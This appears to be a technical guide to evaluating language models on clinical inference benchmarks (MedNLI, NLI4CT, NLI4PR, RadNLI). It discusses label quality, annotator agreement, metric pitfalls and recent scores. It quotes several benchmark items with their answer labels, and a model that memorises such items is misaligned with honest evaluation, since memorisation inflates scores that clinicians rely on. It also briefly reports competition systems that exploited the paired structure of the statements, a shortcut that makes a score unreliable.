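# Evaluating language models on MedNLI and other clinical inference benchmarks: precision, recall and what F1 hides

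## What clinical natural language inference asks of a model

In natural language inference (NLI), a model receives a premise and a hypothesis. It must take the premise as given and assign the hypothesis one of three labels: entailment if it is definitely true, contradiction if it is definitely false, and neutral if it might be true. In clinical NLI, the premise comes from medical writing, such as a sentence in a hospital note or a section of a trial report. The best-known test is MedNLI, a set of 14,049 sentence pairs that Romanov and Shivade (2018) introduced in *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*. The premises come from real patients' notes, and doctors wrote the hypotheses. Researchers still rank language models by their accuracy on MedNLI.

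In one MedNLI pair, the premise is "ALT, AST, and lactate were elevated as noted above" and the hypothesis is "patient has abnormal lfts". The correct label is entailment. Shivade (2018) spelled out the steps in *Toward language inference in medicine*. A reader has to expand the abbreviations (ALT and AST are liver enzymes, LFTs are liver function tests), see that they are related, and conclude that an elevated measurement is an abnormal one. The note doesn't supply the knowledge these steps require. In another pair, the premise is "Chest x-ray showed mild congestive heart failure" and the hypothesis is "The patient complains of cough". Heart failure can cause a cough, but many patients with a mild case have none, so the label is neutral. In a third pair, the premise describes a patient with type 1 diabetes whose last A1c, a measure of average blood sugar over about three months, was 13.3%.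 The hypothesis is that the patient "maintains strict glucose control". The usual A1c target is around 7%, so the label is contradiction.

MedNLI's clinicians decided what was "definitely" true from the sentence, their knowledge of medicine and common sense, so entailment there means roughly what a doctor would conclude without hesitating. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) uses a stricter, logical definition, in which a premise entails a hypothesis only when every situation that makes the premise true also makes the hypothesis true, and contradicts it only when no situation makes both true. The two standards can give the same pair different labels. In MedNLI, for example, "She was not able to speak, but appeared to comprehend well" entails "Patient had aphasia" (a loss of language from damage to the brain). But a patient with a breathing tube also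 cannot speak and may comprehend perfectly well, so the pair is neutral under the strict definition.

### What makes the pairs hard

Clinical notes are difficult to read. Doctors write in fragments, leave abbreviations undefined and don't correct mistakes. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023), a comparison of twelve models on hospital text, gives the example "no evidence of evidence of fracture". The inferences are also difficult. Romanov and Shivade collected sentence pairs that most of their 2018 models got wrong, and four of those pairs show the main sources of difficulty.

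| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Models' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No CP or fevers. | Patient has no angina | entailment | neutral |
| WBC 12, Hct 41. | WBC slightly elevated | entailment | contradiction |
| Received GI cocktail for h/o GERD, esophageal spasm | Received a proton pump inhibitor | neutral | entailment |
| Head CT was negative for bleed. | The patient has intracranial hemorrhage | contradiction | neutral |

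The angina pair requires knowing that "CP" means chest pain and that angina is chest pain that comes from the heart. The white cell count (WBC) pair requires knowing that the normal range ends at about 11, then comparing two numbers. Romanov and Shivade found that their models rarely did this correctly unless the same value had appeared several times in training. A "GI cocktail" is usually an antacid mixed with a local anaesthetic. Proton pump inhibitors are a different kind of drug, but people with acid reflux (GERD) very often take them, so the hypothesis is likely but doesn't follow from the premise. The brain scan pair involves negation, and the 2018 models were right on such pairs up to about 75% of the time. Most of their errors confused entailment with neutral, that is, what follows with what is merely plausible.

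Those models were small. A current language model can expand the abbreviation CP, but it may still fail to apply such knowledge in an inference. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas tested six models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on inferences about patients and trials. One premise describes a 68-year-old woman with diabetes and severe kidney disease who takes a full dose of the diabetes drug metformin. The model must judge a statement that predicts better blood sugar and long-term protection for her kidneys. The drug is contraindicated at her level of kidney function because it can cause a dangerous build-up of lactic acid. When the researchers tested the models directly on the underlying facts, mean accuracy was 0.918. On the inferences it was 0.25, and on those that combine drug, dose and diagnosis, as the metformin case does, it was 0.04.

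The gap is striking, but the test is small (ten examples for each of four kinds of reasoning) and its answer key is open to dispute. One template pairs the results of a trial that had no comparison group with the statement that the treatment was effective, and the key labels this pair "contradiction". But the treatment may well have worked. Such a trial cannot show that it did, so the pair is neutral by the researchers' own definition. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be errors in the labels.

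### What the ability is for

A model that can infer abnormal liver tests from raised liver enzymes is useful mainly for tasks that require many inferences of the same kind, since people can easily make a single one themselves.

Matching patients to clinical trials is an application that Romanov and Shivade already had in mind. Each trial publishes criteria for who may join, and someone has to compare every criterion with the patient's record. *Am I eligible?* (Aguiar, Zweigenbaum and Naderi, 2025) reproduces the criteria of a trial for essential tremor, a movement disorder. The trial has four inclusion criteria, such as being over 21 and having had conventional treatment fail, and seven exclusion criteria, such as earlier surgery to remove brain tissue. *A Survey on LLM-Assisted Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2025) explains how the results for each criterion determine eligibility. A patient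 who meets any exclusion criterion is ineligible. If a patient meets none of them but fails an inclusion criterion, the trial is irrelevant to that patient. Everyone else is eligible.

Under this rule, a model that judges most criteria correctly can still reject most of the patients who qualify. Suppose it judges each criterion correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent. To clear a patient who qualifies for the tremor trial, it must get all eleven criteria right, which has a probability of 0.9 to the eleventh power, or about 31%. Real errors are not independent, so the true figure would differ, but accuracy per criterion still should not be read as accuracy per patient.

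Aguiar and her colleagues framed the comparison as a single NLI question, with the trial's criteria as the premise and the patient's description as the hypothesis. Their 7,007 pairs have two labels, entailment for eligible patients and contradiction for excluded ones. The open models they prompted reached an F1 (a score out of 100 that reflects both missed cases and false alarms) of 64.7 to 73.1 when the description used medical language, and 56.5 to 71.8 when it used a patient's own words. But real records often lack the information needed to judge a criterion, and a system with two labels can't report that. The matching system *TrialMatchAI* (2025) includes the answer "Unclear". Experts reviewed its output on 950 patient-criterion pairs with synthetic patients. It recognised 96.9% of the exclusion criteria that patients did not violate but only 89.7% of those they did. The lower figure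 is more worrying because an exclusion criterion may be there to protect patients from harm.

A second use, checking summaries of hospital stays, has grown as language models have started to write them. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that breaks a summary into short claims, searches the patient's record for facts relevant to each claim, and uses a language model to judge whether those facts support it. The system marks each claim as Supported, Not Supported or Not Addressed, labels similar to the three used in NLI. In one summary, it marked 27 of 30 claims as supported. One of the other three was that doctors had intubated the patient because of worsening septic shock, but according to the nurses' notes, the patient was intubated for a procedure. A tired doctor could easily miss this error because the sentence reads well.

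People find this checking hard too. On short claims from summaries written by a language model, clinicians agreed 88.5% of the time. Among claims that at least one clinician had marked Not Supported, agreement was 34.0%. Selecting claims this way lowers the figure because it excludes every claim that all the clinicians accepted, but the remaining claims are the ones a checker is meant to find.

Tasks with similar labels can also define them differently. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) includes a prompt for checking claims against a clinician's own summary, with the labels supported, contradicted and not addressed. Under its rules, certainty is part of the claim, so if the summary raises pneumonia as a possibility and the claim states it as fact, the claim is contradicted. The usual NLI definitions would make that pair neutral, because a patient with possible pneumonia may have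 it. The stricter rule makes sense for a medical record, where turning "possible" into "has" is a serious error. But a model that applied MedNLI's labels as it had learned them would get such claims wrong.

Claims about research pose different difficulties from hospital notes. In *NLI4CT*, Jullien, Valentino and colleagues (2023) pointed out that there were more than 400,000 clinical trial reports, far too many for anyone to read when choosing a treatment. Experts wrote 2,400 statements about breast cancer trials for the benchmark, and a section of one or two reports either entails or contradicts each statement. The cancer drug trastuzumab has six brand names and the gene ERBB2 has more than twenty aliases, so the statement and the report may use different names for the same thing. Other statements require arithmetic, such as adding up every cardiac event in one group of patients and comparing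 the total with a given number. None of the models in the original experiments reached an F1 of 0.65.

### Trained classifiers and prompted models

The scores reported for these tests come from fine-tuned classifiers and prompted models. A fine-tuned classifier is a general language model, often a small one, that has been trained further on examples of the task. MedNLI provides 11,232 pairs for this training. The classifier can only output one of the three labels. A prompted model has had no such training. It receives instructions and the pair in ordinary language and writes a reply. If the prompt contains no solved examples, the set-up is called zero-shot.

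In 2023, fine-tuning was clearly ahead of prompting. In the comparison of twelve models, BioClinRoBERTa, a 345-million-parameter model pretrained on biomedical papers and hospital notes, reached an accuracy of 0.900 on MedNLI after fine-tuning. GPT-3, about 500 times larger, reached 0.805 when prompted. That gap has since closed. *HealMed* (Chen, Gao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models zero-shot on 150 English MedNLI pairs, and the best two, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, each got 91.3% right. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) reports 88.6% for GPT-5-mini and 87.6% for GPT-4.1.

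Fine-tuned models still outperform prompted ones on some tasks. In *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026), models sorted orthopaedic notes into six categories, and the best of three zero-shot models reached an F1 of 0.22 in English, far below the fine-tuned classifiers. The zero-shot models were not the strongest available, and the categories probably matter as well, because public text contains many explanations of entailment and contradiction but may never mention a clinic's own six categories. For general text classification, *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found that fine-tuned classifiers were competitive with prompted models and often better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay.

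The same score also means different things for zero-shot models and fine-tuned classifiers. The HealMed prompt names the three labels but does not define them, so a zero-shot model has to rely on its own distinction between "entailment" and "neutral". A fine-tuned classifier has been trained on thousands of examples that show how MedNLI's doctors drew that distinction and reflect any habits they had in writing their sentences, so its 0.90 partly measures how well it has learned this particular test.

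### What a score of 0.90 leaves open

A model's score on a fixed set of test questions can differ greatly from its performance on the questions a clinic asks. In HealMed, a small medical model called MediPhi got 86.0% of the English MedNLI pairs right and GPT-5.4 got 85.3%, a difference of one pair out of 150. On the same pairs in Thai, in translations that medical experts had reviewed, GPT-5.4 scored 84.0% and MediPhi scored 38.0%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three labels.

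Clinical work can differ from MedNLI in more than language. A MedNLI premise averages about 20 words, and the model is given the relevant sentence. A doctor checking a discharge summary must first find that sentence, perhaps among hundreds of notes.

Even on the test itself, models with an accuracy of 0.90 can behave very differently. MedNLI's test set has 1,422 pairs, a third of them for each label, so an accuracy of 0.90 means about 142 errors. A model could spread those errors evenly over the three labels, or make all of them on contradictions. In the second case, it would miss 30% of the statements that the note rules out, which would make it close to useless for checking summaries. The significance of a 0.90 score therefore depends on which pairs the model got wrong, whether it needed the premise to get the others right, and how closely the test resembles the job.

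## Examine how the MedNLI pairs were written and labelled

On MedNLI, a model's answer counts as an error when it differs from the label one doctor had in mind while writing the hypothesis. A second doctor checked very few of these labels. The significance of an error therefore depends on how the doctors worked and how often a colleague would have agreed with them.

### From hospital notes to sentence pairs

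The premises come from MIMIC-III, a database of about 2.1 million de-identified notes on 38,597 intensive care patients. To protect privacy, the team used only notes on patients who had died, as Shivade (2019) explained in *MedNLI*, the dataset's official page. The team's clinicians recommended the Past Medical History section as the richest source of inferences. A simple program located that section by its heading, a second program split the text into sentences, and the researchers drew a random sample. Some premises, such as "Head CT was negative for bleed", read more like reports on the current stay than like history, so the first program probably captured some text from neighbouring sections.

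Romanov and Shivade showed each sentence to a clinician, who wrote three new sentences about the same patient: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. These became the entailment, neutral and contradiction hypotheses. In the instructions' example, if the premise is "Patient has type II diabetes", it is definitely true that the patient has a chronic condition and possibly true that the patient has hypertension.

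The example of a definitely false sentence was "The patient's insulin levels are normal without any medications". This is a poor example because many people with type 2 diabetes produce normal or even high amounts of insulin but respond weakly to it. The sentence might be true, so the pair is neutral by the instructions' own definitions. The team probably meant blood sugar. The 2017 release page, *MedNLI* on PhysioNet (the repository that hosts the data), has a differently worded example that also refers to normal insulin levels.

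Two radiologists and two residents (doctors still in specialist training) wrote hypotheses for 4,683 premises in six weeks, almost 1,200 premises each if they shared the work evenly. This produced 14,049 pairs, which the researchers split into 11,232 for training, 1,395 for development (tuning a model before the final test) and 1,422 for testing. They kept the three pairs for each premise together, so no test premise also occurs in training. Every premise has one hypothesis per label, so the test set has 474 pairs for each label. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (Herlihy and Rudinger, 2021) reports test results that add up to the same number.

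### What a kappa of 0.78 implies

The only measurement of agreement comes from a pilot study. The two radiologists received 100 premises each and discarded 16 in total that supported no useful inference, often because de-identification had garbled them. That left 184 premises and 552 pairs. Each radiologist then labelled the pairs the other had written, and Romanov and Shivade compared the two sets of labels using Cohen's kappa.

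Kappa measures how far two people's agreement exceeds what they would reach by chance. If p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e the share expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The pilot's kappa was 0.78. *SemClinBr*, a paper on labelled clinical notes in Portuguese, reports a convention in which 0.8 or more is good and anything between 0.67 and 0.8 is tolerable.

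Romanov and Shivade did not publish the raw agreement, but it can be estimated from the kappa of 0.78. The writers produced equal numbers of each label, so a reader answering at random would match a third of them, whatever mix of answers the reader gave. With chance agreement at one third, raw agreement is 1/3 + 0.78 × 2/3, or about 85%. The radiologists therefore agreed on roughly 471 of the 552 pairs and disagreed on 81. Boguslav and Cohen, in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, complained that researchers rarely explain how they calculated chance agreement, and the MedNLI paper doesn't explain it either. The method makes little difference here, because even if chance agreement were 40%, raw agreement would rise only to 87%. With a pilot of this size, the estimate is uncertain by about three points in each direction.

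Most of the disagreements were about whether a hypothesis was definitely true or only maybe true. One radiologist would judge by what is generally true, while the other would think of exceptions, such as a patient who was lying or pregnant. If all 81 disagreements had been of this kind, the radiologists would have disagreed on 22% of the 368 pairs written as entailment or neutral, and on none of the contradictions. The actual split was less extreme, but when a model gets a contradiction wrong, the label is still less likely to be at fault than when the model confuses entailment with neutral.

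The same pattern appears in the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a set of 570,000 pairs about photo captions. MedNLI copied the procedure used to build it. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) reports a kappa of 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and only 0.60 for neutral.

After the pilot, the MedNLI team discussed the disagreements with the clinicians, concluded that the guidelines were clear, and recruited the two residents. The team lacked the time and money to collect second labels for the final dataset. The kappa of 0.78 therefore measures only the agreement between two radiologists at the start of the project, and nobody measured how well the residents agreed with them or with each other.

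### Whether 85% is a ceiling

A model may be able to score above 85% through medical judgement even if two doctors agree on only 85% of the pairs, so a score of 0.90 doesn't prove that it imitated the writers. Boguslav and Cohen found 20 systems, in six papers, that had scored higher than the agreement between the people who labelled their data. Such comparisons often set a model's F1 beside a kappa, which is fair only when chance agreement is close to zero. MedNLI's three labels are equally common, so chance agreement is about one in three, and an accuracy of 0.90 should be compared with the 85% agreement rather than the kappa of 0.78.

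In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) simulated two annotators who labelled items with some randomness, then trained a simple model on labels from both. The annotators reached an F1 of 0.58 against each other, while the model's F1 against them averaged 0.67. Random slips by either annotator can cause the two to disagree, but a model that has averaged out the slips in its training data adds none of its own.

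How far a model could score above 85% on MedNLI depends on how doctors' disagreements are spread across the pairs. For example, if all pairs are equally open to dispute and each doctor gives the label most doctors would choose 92% of the time, two doctors agree when both choose that label (0.92 × 0.92 = 0.846) or both make the same wrong choice (at most 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.006). Together these give about 85% agreement, as in the pilot. A model that always gave the majority's answer would then match the writer's label on 92% of the pairs.

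Suppose instead that doctors are unanimous on 71% of the pairs and evenly split between two labels on the other 29%. Two doctors would again agree 85% of the time. On the split pairs, any answer would match the writer's label only half the time, so even the best model would score 85%.

The real pairs probably lie between these cases. A model with excellent medical judgement and no knowledge of the writers should then score between 85% and 92%, with a few points of uncertainty because the pilot was small. Fine-tuned classifiers and the best prompted models already score around 90%, which is within this range.

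A model can raise its score by learning how particular people write. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested this on three general datasets with known writers. Telling a model who wrote each item raised its accuracy on all three, by 1.6 to 4.2 points. They also tested models on items by writers who were absent from the training data. Accuracy fell by as much as 23 points on OpenBookQA, a set of 5,457 science questions by 84 people. The effect was weak on MNLI, a general NLI set with about 400,000 pairs by 380 people, and differences in the difficulty of each writer's items seemed to explain most of it.

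MedNLI has far fewer writers than either, and its split separates premises but not writers, so the same doctors' sentences are very likely in both the training and test sets. Geva and colleagues recommended using different writers for the two sets, but nobody can divide MedNLI this way from the published files, because the fields that Shivade's page describes do not include the writer.

The zero-shot scores show that a model can exceed 85% without being fine-tuned on these doctors' habits, unless the pairs were already in its training data. The best zero-shot score, 91.3%, comes from only 150 pairs, so its margin of error is between four and five points, which is too wide to show whether medical judgement alone can reach 92%.

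### How many labels are doubtful

SNLI gives an idea of how many MedNLI labels might have failed a check by other annotators. Bowman and colleagues had four more people label about 57,000 SNLI pairs, and accepted a label if at least three of the five people chose it. The accepted label differed from the writer's in 6.8% of cases, and another 2.0% had no majority. At the same rates, about 125 of MedNLI's 1,422 test labels would fail this check, while a model with an accuracy of 0.90 makes 142 errors. The two groups of pairs would overlap only in part, since a model sometimes agrees with a bad label. The doctors who wrote MedNLI may also have been more careful than SNLI's crowdworkers. But the comparison suggests that doubtful labels could account for a good part of the model's errors.

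Five annotators are sometimes too few to settle a label. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of about 3,100 SNLI and MNLI pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. The majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. The study covered only the most disputed pairs, so the changed labels make up just 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets.

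Two of their examples show different kinds of doubt. In the first, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The original label was entailment, by three votes to two, but 93 of the 100 new labels were neutral. The old label was a mistake, like calling it certain that a patient with acid reflux takes a proton pump inhibitor. In the second, a person glides at sunrise with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person "is falling to safety". The new labels split 50 to 50 between entailment and neutral. Changing the label can't fix a pair like this, because people read it differently. Plank (2022) argued in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation* that much disagreement of this kind is genuine and that researchers should not treat it as noise.

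Most of a strong model's remaining errors may be on disputed pairs. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) examined 40 MNLI pairs where the answer from Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, did not match the answer key. All 40 involved some ambiguity, and for one pair, 31 of 100 people had chosen the model's answer.

Disputed items can also hide real differences in skill. *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared three language models with three radiologists on chest X-rays that five other radiologists had labelled. For "support devices", such as tubes and pacemakers, the three radiologists reached an F1 of 0.98 where all five labellers agreed, and two of the models were more than 22 points behind. Where only three of the five agreed, the radiologists fell to 0.72 while the models stayed at about 0.76.

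Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting scores separately for each level of annotator agreement. This is impossible with MedNLI because each pair has only one label. The test set may contain a hundred pairs on which doctors would disagree, but the files don't show which ones they are.

### Auditing the labels

An automated audit of MedCalc-Bench, a test in which models calculate medical scores from patient notes, flagged 279 of its 1,047 test answers (26.6%) as likely errors, according to *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025). A physician who reviewed seven suspicious cases agreed with the audit on all of them. This rate cannot be applied to MedNLI, because doctors wrote every MedNLI label themselves and the task involves no formulas.

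Nobody appears to have published a comparable audit of MedNLI. PhysioNet republished the dataset in 2019 without changing the data. PhysioNet's *MedNLI for Shared Task at ACL BioNLP 2019*, an additional test set for a competition, takes new premises from the same kind of notes but does not re-examine the old labels.

A user of MedNLI can audit its labels by drawing 150 test pairs at random, 50 for each label, and having two or more clinicians label them independently without seeing the key. The clinicians need PhysioNet credentials because access to the data is restricted. The share of pairs on which they all reject MedNLI's label estimates the rate of label error. If the true rate is 8%, the estimate will usually fall within about four points of it. The user can then calculate the model's accuracy on the pairs where the clinicians and the key all agree, and treat its errors there as real.

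Checking only the pairs the model got wrong would save time but overstate the model's performance, because it would miss bad labels that the model matched, and these raise its score. Madaan and colleagues also found such a label in MNLI, which Llama matched but most people rejected.

### What the design leaves out

Each MedNLI premise is a single sentence, and a clinician has already confirmed that something useful follows from it. Real notes contain many sentences from which nothing relevant follows, and MedNLI doesn't test whether a model can ignore them.

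A single sentence also gives little information about time. In one MedNLI pair, the premise is that a patient became more breathless in hospital and needed BiPAP, a form of breathing support, followed by a high-flow oxygen mask. The hypothesis, "The patient is on room air" (without extra oxygen), is labelled a contradiction. That label is right for the moment the premise describes, but a week later the patient might well have been breathing room air, and both statements would be true. The instructions required each hypothesis to be about the same patient but not the same moment, so the label assumes that the two sentences describe the same moment. A model reading a whole chart could not safely assume this.

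Each MedNLI pair has one premise, so it also can't contain conflicting sources. In a real record, one note may list a patient as never having smoked and another may list her as having quit in 2015. A model then has to select one entry as correct or report that they disagree, and no MedNLI label covers that situation.

The patients are also unusual, because they had all needed intensive care and had all died. Herlihy and Rudinger point out that such records contain more complex and severe cases than the general population does. Outpatient clinicians see far more mild, stable and resolved conditions, along with many normal results, and MedNLI gives little evidence about how a model handles them.

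Finally, the doctors wrote the hypotheses on request, in equal numbers for each label. The record supported nine in ten claims in the machine-written hospital summary described earlier, so a test with a third of each label has a very different mix from the actual task. The false sentences also differ in kind from the false claim in that summary. Herlihy and Rudinger warn that experts short of time have an incentive to write inferences that are correct but trivial. One MedNLI premise reports that an infant "emerged with spontaneous cry", and the false sentence written for it is that the infant was stillborn. The summary's false claim was much subtler, giving the wrong reason for an intubation that had taken place.

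## Choose a test set that matches the intended use

Several other test sets cover texts that MedNLI leaves out, but they use different tasks, so a score of 0.80 on one is not directly comparable to 0.80 on another.

The test set most similar to MedNLI is the one from the MEDIQA 2019 competition, which PhysioNet also hosts. Clinicians wrote its hypotheses in the same way for new premises, so it serves as a second MedNLI test with the same limits. RadNLI pairs sentences from chest X-ray reports. Both sentences come from real reports, and experts added only the labels. BioNLI uses abstracts of research papers. The premise is the evidence in the abstract, and the hypothesis is a conclusion, such as how one protein affects another. The true hypotheses are the papers' own conclusions, and a program made the false ones by altering those conclusions, for example by swapping the two proteins. The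 other two sets, mentioned earlier, use trial documents. NLI4CT has statements about breast cancer trials, and NLI4PR is for matching patients with trials.

| Test set | Premise | Source of the hypotheses | Labels | Pairs | Balance of labels | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedNLI | Sentence from a hospital note | Doctors | 3 | 14,049 (1,422 for testing) | Equal | Accuracy |
| MEDIQA 2019 | Sentence from a hospital note | Doctors | 3 | 405, all for testing | Equal | Accuracy |
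| RadNLI | Sentence from a chest X-ray report | Other sentences from real reports | 3 | 960 (480 for testing) | Unequal | Accuracy |
| NLI4CT | Section of one or two trial reports | Cancer trial experts | 2 | 2,400 (500 for testing) | Equal | F1 for entailment, published as macro-F1 |
| NLI4PR | Eligibility criteria of a trial | Patient profiles from the TREC 2022 competition, plus versions in lay language | 2 | 7,007 (1,578 for testing) | Not fixed in advance | Macro-F1 |
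| BioNLI | Evidence from a research abstract | Authors' conclusions and machine-altered versions | 2 | Thousands | Unequal | Macro-F1 |

### Building NLI4CT

Jullien and colleagues took 1,000 breast cancer trial reports from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry, and divided each into four sections: eligibility criteria, intervention, results and adverse events. Four experts, some of whom organise cancer trials, wrote the statements, though one of them did most of the writing. An expert first wrote a true statement that described one trial or compared two, and that required reading several lines of a section. The expert then edited the statement to make it false, keeping its style and length where possible. The guidelines ruled out words such as "maybe", and the researchers removed any statement that was not definite. Creating the set took about 260 hours of work.

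Because of the editing step, the true and false statements are worded alike, but they also come in pairs. *SemEval-2023 Task 7* (Jullien, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) reports that two systems in the first NLI4CT competition exploited this by comparing the statements that shared a premise, labelling the more convincing one entailment and automatically labelling the other contradiction. One of these systems won, with an F1 of 0.856. A clinician checking a real claim has no paired false statement to compare it with. MedNLI can be exploited in the same way, since each premise has exactly one hypothesis per label, so a tester should show the model one premise and one hypothesis at a time.

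Some NLI4CT labels may also be wrong. Three volunteers relabelled 100 test statements and matched the answer key 85% of the time on average. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is 50%, so 85% agreement with the key would give a kappa of only 0.70. The reported kappa of 0.83 therefore probably measures agreement among the volunteers, and corresponds to about 92% agreement. If so, the volunteers agreed with each other more than with the key, and either they shared some mistakes or the key contains some.

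### When the text doesn't settle the question

NLI4CT has no neutral label, so a statement that the report neither supports nor contradicts must still be labeled entailment or contradiction. *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models* (Jullien, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) describes the closed-world assumption used in such cases, under which the reader assumes that the report contains everything relevant and treats missing evidence as evidence against the statement. In the paper's example, the statement is that a trial has two separate cohorts (groups of participants), and the premise mentions only a daily 10 mg dose of the drug empagliflozin. The label is contradiction because the premise names no second group.

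The same rule would change many MedNLI labels. In the pair about the "GI cocktail", the premise is that a patient with acid reflux received this mixture, and the hypothesis is that the patient received a proton pump inhibitor. MedNLI labels the pair neutral, because the mixture normally contains no such drug but the patient may have received one as well. Under NLI4CT's rule, the label would be contradiction, because the premise doesn't mention a proton pump inhibitor. A model could therefore understand the medicine and still be marked wrong on either benchmark for following the other's rule.

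The closed-world rule suits a trial registry, where the intervention section is supposed to list every treatment. It is risky for hospital notes, because doctors leave out most of what is true of a patient. A summary checker that followed it would report a contradiction whenever the relevant note was missing.

Under the closed-world rule, missing information can also count as support. One NLI4CT statement is that patients with liver disease are eligible for a trial, and the evidence is that none of the criteria exclude them. Some cases become ambiguous because missing information can count for or against a statement. One MedNLI pair, labeled neutral, has the premise "He denied headache or nausea or vomiting" and the hypothesis "He is afebrile" (has no fever). Under a closed-world rule, a reader could answer "contradiction" because the premise doesn't mention a normal temperature, or "entailment"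 because it doesn't mention a fever.

The pair about the two cohorts would probably be neutral under the stricter, three-label definition that Jullien and colleagues used in their test with the metformin case. This is because a report can describe a dose without describing every group.

A tester who uses a two-label set should tell the model which rule applies. *When Verification Fails* (2026) includes prompts for both, written for claims about trials, tables and charts. The closed-world prompt tells the model to accept a claim only if the evidence explicitly supports every part of it. The open-world prompt tells the model not to reject a claim just because evidence is missing. Without such an instruction, a model may lose points for caution that a clinic would want.

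NLI4PR departs further from the usual definitions, because Aguiar and colleagues used "entailment" to mean that the patient can enrol. A list of criteria never implies that a particular 55-year-old woman takes a multivitamin, so nearly every eligible patient would be labelled neutral under MedNLI's rules. The wording of the question therefore matters a great deal. In *Impact de l’affinage de modèles génératifs pour l’inférence en langue naturelle*, Kebdi, Longuépée and colleagues (2026) first asked Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, to classify the relation between premise and hypothesis, and it reached a macro-F1 of 62.9%. When they asked whether the patient was eligible, it reached 76.1%, close to the best fine-tuned model's 76.9%.

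### Labels, guessing and the official metric

A model that guesses at random gets half the answers right on NLI4CT, which has two labels, but only a third on MedNLI, which has three. The kappa formula corrects for this by calculating how much of the distance from chance to a perfect score a model covers. An accuracy of 0.90 on MedNLI covers (0.90 − 0.33) / 0.67, or 85%, of that distance, while an accuracy of 0.79 on NLI4CT covers 58%.

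The organisers of the 2023 NLI4CT competition called its official metric macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for entailment and contradiction. But they reported 0.667 for a program that always answers "entailment", which is the program's F1 for entailment alone. Its F1 for contradiction is zero, so its macro-F1 would be 0.333. The program would also have beaten every model in the original NLI4CT experiments, where the best F1 was 0.644.

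The choice of metric can reverse a ranking. Jullien and colleagues published each system's precision and recall, from which the number of statements it accepted can be calculated. One system accepted 242 of the 250 true statements but also 198 of the 250 false ones, and scored an official F1 of 0.701. Another accepted 187 true and 114 false statements and scored 0.679. The second system was right more often (65% against 59%), and its macro-F1 would have been higher (0.64 against 0.52).

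The problem seems to have continued in 2024, when the second competition centred on an edited version of the statements. *SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) reports a top macro-F1 of 0.80 on the original test set. But *UniBuc at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Micluța-Câmpeanu, Creangă and colleagues, 2024) mentions that the team had to adapt the official script to score contradictions, which suggests that the script again scored entailment alone.

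### Recent scores on NLI4CT

Kebdi and colleagues reported both accuracy and macro-F1 in their paper for TALN, a French conference on language processing. They tested models zero-shot, with two solved examples in the prompt, and after fine-tuning on the NLI4CT training set. Each figure below is the mean of three runs with the best prompt or choice of examples.

| Model | Method | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 (%) |
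|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Zero-shot | 66.5 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Two examples | 71.3 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 76.1 | 76.0 |
| Phi-4 | Zero-shot | 73.9 | 73.3 |
| Phi-4 | Two examples | 77.3 | 77.3 |
| Phi-4 | Fine-tuned | 79.2 | 79.2 |

A larger model can do as well without fine-tuning. In the 2025 study of prompts, GPT-4o-mini reached a macro-F1 of 0.643 when it answered directly and 0.800 when it reasoned step by step first. *Enhancing Clinical Trial Analysis through Large Language Models* (Chandrasegaran and Htait, LREC 2026) found that Qwen-32B, a general model that reasons before answering, exceeded the best earlier results on the entailment task without fine-tuning. Larger general models also outperformed models adapted to medicine.

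All these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of how the strongest current models would do. They are more useful for showing where errors occur. *Assessing the Difficulty of Inference Types in Natural Language Inference* (Aguiar, Zweigenbaum and Naderi, 2026), another LREC paper, added 1,949 annotations to NLI4CT covering 17 types of inference. Logical inferences lowered the performance of three Qwen models, while numerical ones lowered that of Flan-T5-XL and Mixtral. A tester whose application depends on comparing doses or event counts can use such annotations to score numerical statements separately.

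A good MedNLI score does not guarantee a good score on NLI4CT. SciFive, a biomedical model, had set a record on MedNLI. Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues tested a version already fine-tuned on MedNLI, and it reached an F1 of 0.56 on NLI4CT, below the 0.667 for always answering "entailment". Part of the drop may come from the model's third label, which NLI4CT does not use, and part from NLI4CT's premises, which are about ten times as long as MedNLI's.

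### Translated test sets

Hospitals that don't write their notes in English can use a translation of MedNLI. *TurkMedNLI* (Oğul et al., 2025) describes Russian, Vietnamese and Turkish versions. The Russian team ran every pair through two translation services, and bilingual reviewers with medical advisers chose the better result and corrected it. Only 32.3% of the machine translations were acceptable unchanged. Pre-medical students revised the Vietnamese version. For the Turkish version, a language model expanded the abbreviations before a second model translated the text, and doctors checked a sample.

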